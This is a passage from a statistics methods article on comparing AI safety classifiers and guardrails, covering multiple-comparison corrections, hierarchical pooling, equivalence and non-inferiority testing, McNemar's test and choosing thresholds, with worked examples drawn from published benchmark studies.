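The guarantee applies to the whole list of findings, averaged over repeated studies, so it does not cover a single finding picked from the list for a press release. Adding obviously bad classifiers can also weaken the guarantee for the rest. If Y had a p-value of 0.044, it would miss its threshold of 0.04. With five such classifiers added, the threshold would rise to 0.045 and Y would count as a finding. Under Holm, adding them would not change the results for the other classifiers.

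Another limitation is that the original proof assumes independent tests, though later work extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons of all pairs meet neither condition, because the errors in A − B and B − C tend to have opposite signs. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version allows any dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.28 for five comparisons. Only V would then pass, so controlling the supposedly more lenient error rate would yield fewer findings than Holm.

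Controlling the false discovery rate suits a screen whose findings are only candidates for another test. For example, a team might screen 200 combinations of judge models and prompts, then test the promising ones on fresh items. Each false lead would add one more evaluation, and the team could control the familywise error rate in the second round. But a large number of candidates does not by itself justify a lenient correction. Pawitan and Sjölander recount that geneticists adopted a Bonferroni threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for genome-wide studies after years of wasted effort on leads that failed to replicate.

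Researchers can also choose comparisons after seeing the results and estimate how many reflect real differences. A 2011 method by Goeman and Solari gives a lower limit on that number for any selection, provided the analysis includes every comparison the researcher chose from. In the cancer study, it gives 95% confidence that at least one of the top three differences is real, but it does not identify which.

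### The case against routine correction

Some researchers reject correction altogether. Rothman (1990) argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that each true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being rejected, however many are tested, so errors increase only because there are more tests. He also argued that correction hides real effects and treats chance as the default explanation, even though scientists expect to find regularities.

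In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, Perneger (1998) objected that the meaning of one result should not depend on how many others the researcher looked at. By the logic of correction, a doctor could call a patient's blood count abnormal, then declare it normal after ordering another test. Perneger also asked where the family of tests ends, since it could include unpublished tests, later papers or a researcher's whole career. He predicted that if correction became routine, cynical researchers would publish one p-value at a time.

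Both critics thought that correction addresses only the hypothesis that every null hypothesis is true. Frane replies that this confuses Bonferroni with a single overall test. Bonferroni and Holm have strong control, so they support a statement about each comparison. Frane grants that choosing a family is partly subjective, but argues that choosing a sample size is too, and that neither choice is arbitrary. Frane would address missed effects with a larger sample, because relaxing the error rate would make any discovery easier to claim.

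Rothman's point about a single null hypothesis is correct for a comparison that the reader picked in advance. But leaderboard readers look at the top of the table, so the results determine which classifiers they compare. The objection to correcting across unrelated questions is stronger, because testing response times in the same paper shouldn't lower the p-value threshold for a difference in AUC.

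Perneger's exceptions cover much of the work in benchmark studies. He accepts correction when researchers repeat the same test in many subgroups or search for associations without a prior hypothesis. He also considers it correct for repeated decisions, such as using samples to accept or reject batches of light bulbs. A company makes this kind of decision when it chooses filters from benchmark results.

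### Pulling noisy estimates together

Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason: they doubt that any two groups are exactly equal. They therefore worry less about false rejections than about claims that get the direction of a difference wrong or exaggerate its size. They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model instead, which moves the estimates towards each other and sets the width of the intervals largely from the data.

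Applied to a benchmark, the model treats the classifiers' true AUCs as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each observed AUC equals the true one plus noise with standard deviation σ. The data determine μ and τ along with the individual AUCs. For given values of these, the estimate for a classifier is a weighted average of its observed AUC and μ, with weights 1/σ² and 1/τ². It follows that

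estimated difference = observed difference × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

and the ratio of the difference to its uncertainty falls by a factor of √(1 + σ²/τ²). Suppose σ is 0.03 and two classifiers have observed AUCs 0.10 apart, which is 2.36 standard errors if the errors are independent.

| True spread between classifiers (τ) | Estimated difference | Ratio to its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 2.11 |
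| 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.67 |
| 0.015 | 0.02 | 1.05 |

The model shrinks the estimated differences between classifiers only slightly when the classifiers differ widely, but heavily when most of the observed spread is noise. It also has to account for the correlation that comes from testing the classifiers on the same items. This correlation reduces the noise in the differences, so a model that ignored it would pull the estimates too close together.

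Gelman and colleagues tested a hierarchical model in 1,000 simulations of eight schools, with true effects that varied much less than the noise. Each simulation had 28 pairwise comparisons. Uncorrected testing found 7% of them significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. The hierarchical model found 0.5% significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations without correction and in 5% with the model. When real differences are large, the model can support more claims than a correction does, as it did when compared with a false discovery rate correction on average mathematics scores in US states.

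The Bayesian model's main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, the researcher has no reason to expect one classifier to do better than another. A panel that mixes small guardrail models with large general models violates this assumption unless the Bayesian model includes size and type as predictors. τ is also hard to estimate from only a handful of classifiers. Unlike Holm and max-T with valid p-values, the Bayesian approach does not guarantee a 5% error rate for every possible set of true values. Max-T's simultaneous intervals already limit errors of direction, so concern about those errors alone does not require a Bayesian model.

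Evaluations of language models have begun to use the method. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) models repeated responses within test items, and items within combinations of model and task. It recommends partial pooling especially when some items have many more responses than others. Partial pooling is particularly risky for safety classifiers, though, because it also pulls a bad filter's estimate towards the average. If σ equals τ, a filter with an observed AUC of 0.70 in a panel averaging 0.80 would get an estimate of 0.75.

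### What a missed weak filter costs

Strict correction protects against false claims of superiority, but it also lowers the chance of detecting inferiority. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* summarises Greenland's argument that whether to correct strictly should depend on the consequences of each error. For an airport metal detector, for example, missing a weapon is more serious than a false alarm.

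Suppose a company compares 22 filters with a reference, and one of them is worse by 2.8 standard errors. An uncorrected test detects the weak filter 80% of the time and wrongly flags an average of 0.5 of the other 21 as worse. Bonferroni detects it 40% of the time and almost never flags a good one. Uncorrected testing therefore prevents an average of 0.4 misses but adds 0.5 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one such panel in ten contains a weak filter, a miss would have to be more than about 13 times as bad.

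Even a threshold of 13 may be easy to meet when a false alarm means rerunning a benchmark and a miss means deploying a filter that lets harmful requests through. A false claim of superiority can also cause harm, because a company may replace a good filter with one that only looked better by chance. Researchers can therefore reasonably apply the correction to claims that a classifier is better and use a less strict threshold for warnings that one may be worse, provided they state both rules in advance and follow up the warnings with new data.

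A company should not deploy a filter just because a test failed to show that it is inferior. If the company instead requires evidence that the filter is good enough, the dangerous error is approving one that isn't, and a stricter correction makes approval harder. Benchmark authors do not know which of these decisions their readers face, so they should publish the uncorrected p-values and standard errors next to the corrected results.

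## When may a study say that two classifiers perform equally well?

In Ray's panel, 21 of the 22 simultaneous intervals included zero. This does not show that those 21 judges rank harmful texts as well as the reference classifier, Gemma-2-9B, because the intervals also included many other values. A typical interval extended about 0.08 to either side of its estimate, so the judge could have been noticeably better or worse than the reference.

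Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calls it a fallacy to infer equivalence from non-significance. Significance depends on the size of the study as well as on the classifiers. With few items, a test may miss a real difference because it has little power, and with very many, even a negligible difference can be significant. If non-significance counted as proof of equality, a developer could show that a weak filter matches a strong one by testing both on twenty prompts.

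### Two one-sided tests

A study can show that the difference between two AUCs is smaller than the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that the researcher treats as having no practical importance. To show this, the researcher needs data that reject the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin. No study can show that two AUCs are exactly equal, because every confidence interval has some width.

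The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Schuirmann examined in 1987 as a way to compare two formulations of a drug. For a margin δ, it tests two null hypotheses, each at the 5% level:

1. The true difference is −δ or lower.
2. The true difference is δ or higher.

The researcher claims equivalence only after rejecting both. For an estimated difference *D* with standard error SE, this requires

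(*D* + δ) / SE > 1.645 and (δ − *D*) / SE > 1.645.

The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because at most one of their null hypotheses can be true. If the true difference is 0.06 and the margin is 0.05, a false claim of equivalence requires rejecting the hypothesis that the difference is at least 0.05, which has at most a 5% chance.

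Rearranging the inequalities gives a simpler rule, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval, *D* ± 1.645 × SE, to lie between −δ and δ. Using a 90% interval instead of a 95% one keeps the overall error rate at 5%, because the error rate is 5% at each end and a true difference can lie beyond only one end of the margin.

Suppose classifier A's AUC is 0.01 higher than B's, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, and the margin is 0.05. The two test statistics are 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.0 and 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.0, with p-values of about 0.001 and 0.023. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of these, 0.023, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.023 to 0.043. If this is the only comparison, the study may claim equivalence within 0.05.

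Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur.

| AUC difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence within 0.05 shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.023 to 0.043 | no | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.072 to 0.092 | no | no |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.014 to 0.046 | yes | yes |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.047 to 0.113 | yes | no |

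The second row is simply inconclusive. In the third row, the classifiers do differ, but by too little to matter.

Schuirmann compared the procedure with the "power approach", which accepts equality if the ordinary test is not significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference of δ. The power approach can accept equality in a small study but not in a larger one that gives stronger evidence for it. With a margin δ of 0.05, a standard error of 0.0179 is just small enough for 80% power. An estimated difference of 0.034 is then not significant, so the power approach accepts equality even though the 90% interval extends beyond the margin, to 0.063. If a much larger study had a standard error of 0.005 and found a difference of 0.012, the power approach would not accept equality, because the difference is significant, even though the 90% interval would be within the margin, from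 0.004 to 0.020.

### Replacing a filter with a cheaper one

A company that wants to replace its filter with a cheaper one only needs to know that the new filter is not worse by more than the margin. It can use a non-inferiority test, which is just one of the two one-sided tests, because it doesn't matter if the new filter is better. If *D* is the new filter's AUC minus the old one's, the company has to reject the hypothesis that *D* is −δ or lower. In the worked case, the p-value is 0.001 if the new filter's AUC is 0.01 higher than the old one's, and 0.023 if it is 0.01 lower.

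Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared a glass-box model, whose predictions are sums of terms that people can read, with nine alternatives for predicting past heart attacks. With a margin of 0.005 in AUC, the glass-box model was non-inferior to all nine on every set of inputs (Holm-adjusted p < 0.001). It scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a pretrained model with a nearly identical AUC, took 1,154 seconds.

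Equivalence was harder to show. The study showed it for eight of the nine alternatives on its main set of inputs. The exception was TabPFN v2, whose AUC was 0.0042 lower than the glass-box model's, with a 90% interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053. The upper end exceeds the 0.005 margin, so the study cannot claim that the two are equivalent. But this is only because the glass-box model may be better by more than the margin, which is no reason against using it.

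Repeated non-inferiority tests can hide a gradual decline. If each new filter may be up to 0.05 worse than the one it replaces, four replacements could lower the AUC by 0.20 while every test passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a newer language model takes over as a judge of research proposals, and it similarly cautions that its limits on single effects do not rule out a slow build-up over many generations. A company can avoid missing such a decline by comparing each new filter with the original one.

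### Several claims of equivalence

A list of every classifier that passes an equivalence test needs a correction, just as a list of differences does. If 22 classifiers were all exactly 0.05 worse than the reference, about one on average would wrongly pass an uncorrected test, provided the standard errors are small.

Ray claimed equivalence only if the whole simultaneous interval lay within the margin. The classifier in the worked case fails this stricter test because its interval runs from −0.049 to 0.069. This interval uses the max-T multiplier of about 2.94, which reflects how the 22 contrasts vary together. To pass with the same estimated difference, the classifier would need a standard error below 0.0136, which would take about 2.2 times as many items.

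Ray's rule is slightly stricter than equivalence claims alone require. Each true difference can lie beyond only one end of the margin, so a Bonferroni correction for 22 equivalence tests uses a multiplier of 2.84 instead of the usual 3.05. The worked case would still fail, with an upper end of 0.067. But under Ray's rule, a study can use the same intervals to claim difference or equivalence, with at most a 5% chance of making any false claim of either kind.

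As with claims of superiority, a study needs no correction when a single claim requires every test to pass, for example when a company will switch filters only if the new one is non-inferior on each of five datasets. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. If a good filter has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

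Zhou's study of toxic output from four language models contains both situations. Zhou looked for two models that were equivalent on two measures, average toxicity and the average toxicity of the most toxic tenth of outputs, but differed in how extreme their worst outputs became. Because a pair had to pass both equivalence tests, Zhou did not correct for running two. But any of the six possible pairs could have supplied the finding, so Zhou divided the 5% significance level by six to correct across pairs.

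Whether a claim of equivalence needs a correction depends on its wording. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "statistically equivalent to every alternative" in a heading. That claim would need no correction, but the result for TabPFN v2 does not support it on the main set of inputs. Saying that eight of the nine alternatives are equivalent would need a correction, because it amounts to eight separate claims.

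### What 132 items can detect

The minimum detectable difference is the true difference that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a single comparison, it is about 2.8 standard errors. The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for this to happen 80% of the time. If the threshold is 2.94 instead of 1.96, the minimum detectable difference is 3.78 standard errors.

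For Ray's 22 contrasts, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.071 to 0.193, with a median of 0.104. The largest value is probably for Llama-3.1-8B, because its contrast had a standard error of about 0.051, as calculated earlier, and 3.78 × 0.051 = 0.193.

None of the 22 intervals was narrow enough to fit within the margin of 0.05, even if the estimated difference had been zero. The most precise contrast had a standard error of about 0.071 / 3.78 = 0.019, so its interval extended about 0.055 to either side of the estimate. The failure to show equivalence therefore reflects the size of the benchmark and is not evidence that the judges differ.

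Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 269 to 1,977 items, depending on the contrast. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, so the required number is roughly

132 × (minimum detectable difference / 0.05)².

| Contrast | Minimum detectable difference | Items from the formula | Items according to Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise | 0.071 | 266 | 269 |
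| Median | 0.104 | 571 | – |
| Least precise | 0.193 | 1,967 | 1,977 |

Rounding explains the small discrepancies. The estimates assume that the share of harmful items stays the same, so a benchmark of 1,977 items would need about 524 harmful ones, compared with 35 now.

Showing that a difference is *smaller* than 0.05 takes more items than detecting one of 0.05. For an 80% chance of success under the same correction, it takes about 25% more if the two classifiers are exactly equal, for a total of roughly 335 to 2,460 items. It takes about 56% more if the true difference is 0.01, and four times as many if it is 0.025. A team that plans to claim equivalence should base the size of its benchmark on these larger numbers.

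Small samples can also produce spurious differences. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that adding noise to a model's input changed the tail index, a measure of how extreme the worst outputs are, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study was likely to detect, but the data may still allow a larger one. In one of Zhang and Yang's comparisons, the estimate was 0.214 standard deviations and the minimum detectable difference was 0.222. The data excluded only effects of 0.344 or more, so a true effect of 0.30 remained possible.

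### Choosing the margin

Researchers should base the margin on the consequences of a difference and state it in advance. Zhou does this for average toxicity, using a margin of 0.10 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds). For these models, that is the difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.0030 and 0.0033, well below the usual gaps between models in toxicity benchmarks.

Zhou doubled the margin for the most toxic tenth of outputs because those estimates are noisier. This is a weaker reason, because noise doesn't make a larger difference less important. A researcher with a noisy measure should collect more data or report that the result is inconclusive. The study's conclusion did stay the same when Zhou halved or doubled the margins.

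Ray predeclared the margin of 0.05, but the account of the AUC comparisons gives no reason for that value. One way to judge it is to look at the variation that users already accept. When Ray reworded the judging prompt, the AUCs of Gemma-2-9B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model varied by about 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. Someone who would reword a prompt without worrying about such a change has little reason to worry about an equally small difference between two judges. By that standard, 0.05 is somewhat generous. (These changes are themselves estimates from 132 items.)

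A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase in ranking errors when AUC is close to 1. A drop in AUC from 0.81 to 0.76 raises the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order from 19% to 24%, while a drop from 0.96 to 0.91 more than doubles it, from 4% to 9%.

The heart study's margin of 0.005 is ten times stricter than Ray's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues prespecified it, but their main text does not say why they chose it. The margin is small compared with the effect of removing two inputs that partly gave away the diagnosis, which lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. But without those inputs, the ten models' average AUCs ranged only from 0.8395 to 0.8440, which is narrower than the margin. The finding that nearly all the models are equivalent therefore depends heavily on whether a difference of 0.005 really is unimportant. That depends on how many more heart attacks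 a screening programme would miss, which an AUC difference does not measure.

The heart study could use such a narrow margin because its test set was large. By the formula above, Ray's benchmark would need about 27,000 to 198,000 items just to detect a difference of 0.005.

A researcher who didn't declare a margin in advance can still calculate the smallest margin the data would support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the interval. In the worked case, it is 0.043 for a single comparison. Ray reports this number for every contrast, and for Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.304. But a claim of equivalence based on this number could never fail, because every dataset supports some margin.

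Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of a judge the same facts about each proposal, to see whether the gap between their scores would close. The gap shrank by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Because they had not set 0.143 in advance, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence. A reader who had chosen a margin of 0.15 before seeing the result could still use the bound to conclude that the facts made no important difference.

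They add that a result should count as inconclusive if its bound is larger than any defensible margin. Their example is a replication that excluded only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more. However, their main text calls this result "null", which readers could easily take to mean no effect.

### A tie based on overlapping intervals

*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that uses a language encoder, without retraining it, to compare each text with stored examples of safe and unsafe content. On the same 1,500 items from the ToxicChat benchmark, this guardrail had an AUC of 0.962 (95% interval 0.944 to 0.977) and WildGuard, a guardrail model with 7 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.963 (0.952 to 0.974). Li and colleagues call this a tie because the intervals overlap, but they give no equivalence margin and no interval for the difference.

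Overlapping intervals are even weaker evidence of equality than a non-significant test. These two intervals would still overlap if the AUCs were 0.027 apart, and with a quarter as many items, they would overlap even if the AUCs were about twice as far apart. Li and colleagues also interpret overlap inconsistently. When their method for detecting attacks spread over several messages led the best alternative by about 0.045, again with overlapping intervals, they called the result "a promising signal" of an advantage.

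The published numbers support a limited claim of equivalence. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0084 and 0.0056. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.010, and its 90% interval would run from about −0.018 to 0.016. Positive correlation would narrow the interval. Perfect negative correlation would make it widest, from about −0.024 to 0.022, so the results would satisfy a margin of 0.05 whatever the correlation. They would not satisfy a margin of 0.005 even with perfect positive correlation, which would give an interval from about −0.006 to 0.004.

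The actual correlation is easy to compute, because Li and colleagues released the raw scores of the larger guardrails and their own code. Anyone who runs that code to get HoloAegis's scores can apply DeLong's method to the pairs.

Equivalence on ToxicChat would not justify replacing WildGuard with HoloAegis. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, HoloAegis had the higher AUC, 0.987 compared with WildGuard's 0.789. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, its AUC was only 0.625, compared with WildGuard's 0.982. A company that needs non-inferiority on all three benchmarks would have to reject HoloAegis, and no correction for multiple comparisons would change that.

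Two filters with equivalent AUCs on a benchmark may still make different mistakes. When Li and colleagues passed the ToxicChat items that HoloAegis was uncertain about to WildGuard, the combined AUC rose to 0.975, higher than either filter's alone. Zhang and Yang found a more extreme case when they compared two versions of Google's Gemma model as judges of research proposals. On average, the new version was stricter by only 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third.

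## How should classifiers be compared at the threshold at which they will run?

A deployed filter blocks or passes each prompt at a single threshold, usually one that blocks few harmless prompts. AUC averages over all false-block rates, including many that no company would accept. Two classifiers with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold in use.

Suppose classifier A scores 80% of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and scores the other 20% as if they were harmless. Classifier B scores every harmful prompt above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.90. At a false-block rate of 1%, A catches 80% of the harmful prompts and B catches none.

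### High AUCs with many misses

Real detectors show a milder version of this. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built detectors from the internal activations of 12 small language models. For each model, the study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Each detector scored a new prompt by its position along that direction. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts.

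The simplest method used the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations as its direction. At a 1% false-block rate, it caught 87% of the harmful prompts in one Llama model and 53% in one Qwen model, a gap of 34 percentage points, although the AUCs were 0.989 and 0.961. These are the two extremes among 12 models, so the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. A second method, which optimised the direction for AUC, raised the average AUC across the models only from 0.975 to 0.982, but the average share caught from 71% to 80%.

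ShieldGemma, a guardrail model with 9 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.939 on the same prompts and caught 30% of the harmful ones. The share it caught depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the threshold was set on ordinary instructions, but 15% to 31% when it was set on XSTest's harmless prompts, which look dangerous. A "1% false-block rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts the study used.

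In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps between types of attack. They tested five detectors on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. They set the thresholds using prompts from real users, aiming for false-block rates of 5% and 1%.

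On Llama-2, the MTK detector had an AUC of 0.936 for one attack family, PAIR, and caught 77% of its prompts at the 5% setting. For another family, SAA, the AUC was slightly higher, at 0.942, but MTK caught only 11% of the prompts. The SAA prompts had nearly identical scores just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them while blocking 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts, which would have raised the false-block rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 42% of the attacks on average across the families, though average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

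### McNemar's test

Once the thresholds are fixed, each classifier either blocks or passes each prompt, and a comparison of two classifiers depends on the prompts where their decisions differ. In an invented example, A and B have the following results:

| Prompts | Both block | Only A blocks | Only B blocks | Neither blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 70 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| 200 harmless | 6 | 11 | 3 | 180 |

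A has a miss rate of 16% and B has one of 26%. The 82 harmful prompts on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If the true miss rates are equal, each of the 18 discordant prompts is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether a split of 14 to 4 is too uneven for that. With *b* discordant prompts in one direction and *c* in the other,

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 10 / √18 = 2.36,

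which gives a p-value of 0.018. Treating the two miss rates as independent would give 0.08.

The normal approximation is rough when few prompts are discordant. The exact version instead uses the binomial distribution and doubles the probability of 4 or fewer heads in 18 fair tosses. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly 4 heads from that result.

| Version | p-value, miss rate | p-value, false-block rate |
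|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| With continuity correction | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| Exact | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| Mid-p | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of several versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%, so it misses many real differences. The standard test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and the test had nearly as much power as the standard one. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction.

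That advice rests on calculations at the 5% significance level, but corrections for many comparisons use much stricter significance thresholds. The exact test's guarantee holds at every significance threshold, which is a good reason to keep it for large families of comparisons.

### Two error rates and two kinds of claim

A study could run a single McNemar test on all 300 prompts, counting which classifier was right. A alone is right on 14 harmful and 3 harmless prompts, and B alone on 4 harmful and 11 harmless ones. The totals are 17 and 15, so the combined test finds no significant difference (p = 0.72). Separate tests on the harmful and harmless prompts show that A misses fewer harmful prompts and B blocks fewer harmless ones, differences that nearly cancel in the total.

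*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) compares image classifiers using McNemar's test on all images and a bootstrap of the share of images correctly identified in each disease class. The two methods can give different results because only McNemar's test counts false alarms.

If a study tests the two rates separately and will report a finding when A is better on *either* one, it has two chances of a false positive. The harmful and harmless prompts are separate samples, so with fixed thresholds the tests are independent and the familywise error rate without correction is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The Holm procedure compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and the larger with 0.05. In the example, the mid-p version of the tests then gives two findings and the exact version gives none, so the study should name its version in advance.

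If the study requires A to be better on *both* rates, each test can use the full 5% significance level, as when a classifier must be better on every dataset. This requirement reduces the study's power.

The "either" rule is too easy to satisfy to be a good way of choosing a filter, whatever correction the study applies, because a developer could win on miss rate just by lowering the threshold and blocking more prompts, harmful and harmless alike. A more useful rule requires both a lower miss rate and a false-block rate that exceeds the other filter's by no more than a margin declared in advance. With a margin of two percentage points, A would fail, because it blocks 8.5% of the harmless prompts and B blocks 4.5%.

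### When the threshold comes from the data

Another way to make the comparison fair is to set each classifier's threshold so that it blocks, say, 1% of the harmless prompts, and then compare miss rates. But the threshold is then an estimate too. In Llorente-Saguer's test set, 1% of the harmless prompts is seven or eight prompts, so a different sample would have moved the threshold.

McNemar's test ignores this, because it treats the decisions as given. For a single classifier that catches a share *c* of *H* harmful prompts, with a threshold estimated from *N* harmless prompts at a false-block rate of α, the variance is approximately

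Var(*c*) = *c*(1 − *c*)/*H* + *s*² × α(1 − α)/*N*,

where *s* is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The first term is the usual variance of a proportion, and the second comes from the threshold. The slope is often steep at low false-block rates, so a small error in the threshold has a large effect on the share caught.

For the Qwen model that caught 53% of harmful prompts, a fixed threshold would give a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.57. Llorente-Saguer reports a bootstrap interval about four times as wide, from 0.33 to 0.62. The difference implies a slope of roughly 20, with variation in the threshold accounting for more than 90% of the variance. Adding harmless prompts would therefore narrow the interval a lot, but adding harmful ones would barely change it.

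To include this uncertainty when comparing two classifiers, a bootstrap has to repeat the choice of threshold:

1. Draw harmful and harmless prompts separately, with replacement, keeping both classifiers' scores for each prompt.
2. For each classifier, find the threshold that blocks 1% of the drawn harmless prompts.
3. Calculate both miss rates on the drawn harmful prompts at those thresholds, and record the difference.
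4. Repeat thousands of times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error.

If the bootstrap reuses the original thresholds instead of choosing them again in each resample, the interval will be too narrow. If the thresholds came from a separate calibration set, the bootstrap should resample that set as well. If a company has already fixed its thresholds and only wants to know how the classifiers perform at them, the thresholds are no longer estimates and McNemar's test is appropriate.

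The bootstrap also needs enough harmless prompts near the threshold. Ray's benchmark has 97 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-block rate would depend on a single prompt, and resampling cannot supply high-scoring harmless prompts that the benchmark lacks. Estimating a false-block rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless prompts.

Bootstrapping cannot correct for calibrating a threshold on the wrong kind of prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, again aiming to block 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, MTK blocked 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model, whereas chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. Resampling the 200 instructions would not have revealed the problem, because every resample would have contained only curated instructions.

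### Correcting across several classifiers

Holm needs only valid p-values, so it works with McNemar's test as it does with DeLong's. *Frequency response compensation to optimize pretrained deep learning models* (2026), a study of lung-nodule classifiers, applies Holm to exact McNemar tests for decisions at the chosen threshold and to DeLong tests for AUC.

The number of tests in the family depends on the claim. When 22 classifiers are each compared with a reference, the "either" rule gives 44 tests. Under the "both" rule, each classifier contributes only the larger of its two p-values, so the Holm procedure corrects for 22 tests.

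An exact test may be unable to reach significance when there are few discordant prompts. With *d* discordant prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)^*d*, which occurs when all of them favour the same classifier. A first Holm threshold of 0.05/44 = 0.0011 therefore requires at least 11 discordant prompts. Two similar guardrails might disagree on only five harmful prompts, and the smallest possible p-value would then be 0.0625.

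Such a comparison can't cause a false positive at a strict significance threshold, so counting it in full makes the correction stricter than necessary. In *Multiple McNemar Tests*, Westfall, Troendle and Pennello (2010) give a method that uses the exact distributions of all the test statistics and still strongly controls the familywise error rate. They also give a bootstrap version that accounts for the correlation between tests.

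Max-T gives simultaneous intervals for differences in miss rate. Each resample includes the scores of all the classifiers, and the researcher finds a new threshold for each classifier before calculating the difference between its miss rate and the reference's. The multiplier comes from the largest standardised error in each resample, as in the bootstrap version for AUC. The same maximum can include differences in false-block rate at fixed thresholds, so that the intervals hold for both rates together.

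### Ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guardrail models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, and 145 were new. Young ran each model once on each prompt, and software converted each answer to "refuse" or "allow".

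Young compared ten models pairwise with McNemar's test, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/45 = 0.0011 for the 45 pairs. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3% (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%), followed by WildGuard-7B with 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). These pointwise intervals overlap, but the difference is significant after correction (McNemar's test, p < 0.001).

The intervals don't account for both models being right or wrong on many of the same prompts. Qwen3Guard was right on about 36 more prompts than WildGuard. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one model would be right on about 388 prompts, and *z* would be 36/√388 = 1.8. A p-value below 0.001 requires *z* to be above 3.29, so exactly one model was right on at most about 120 prompts.

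The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, because accuracy here is 0.647 times the share of harmful prompts caught plus 0.353 times the share of harmless prompts passed. Harmful prompts usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic.

| Model | Harmful caught | Harmless passed | Accuracy in Young's mix | Accuracy if 1% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.1% |
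| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 82.8% | 91.7% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 4.5% | 99.4% | 38.0% | 98.5% |

WildGuard would lead Qwen3Guard in any mix with less than about 13% harmful prompts. If 1% were harmful, LlamaGuard-7B, which came last in the study and blocks almost nothing, would beat both. Separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts give a clearer comparison. Qwen3Guard caught about 37 more harmful prompts than WildGuard and blocked about three more harmless ones. Given the limit of 120, the first difference is significant even after a Bonferroni correction, but the second is too small to be significant under any version of the test.

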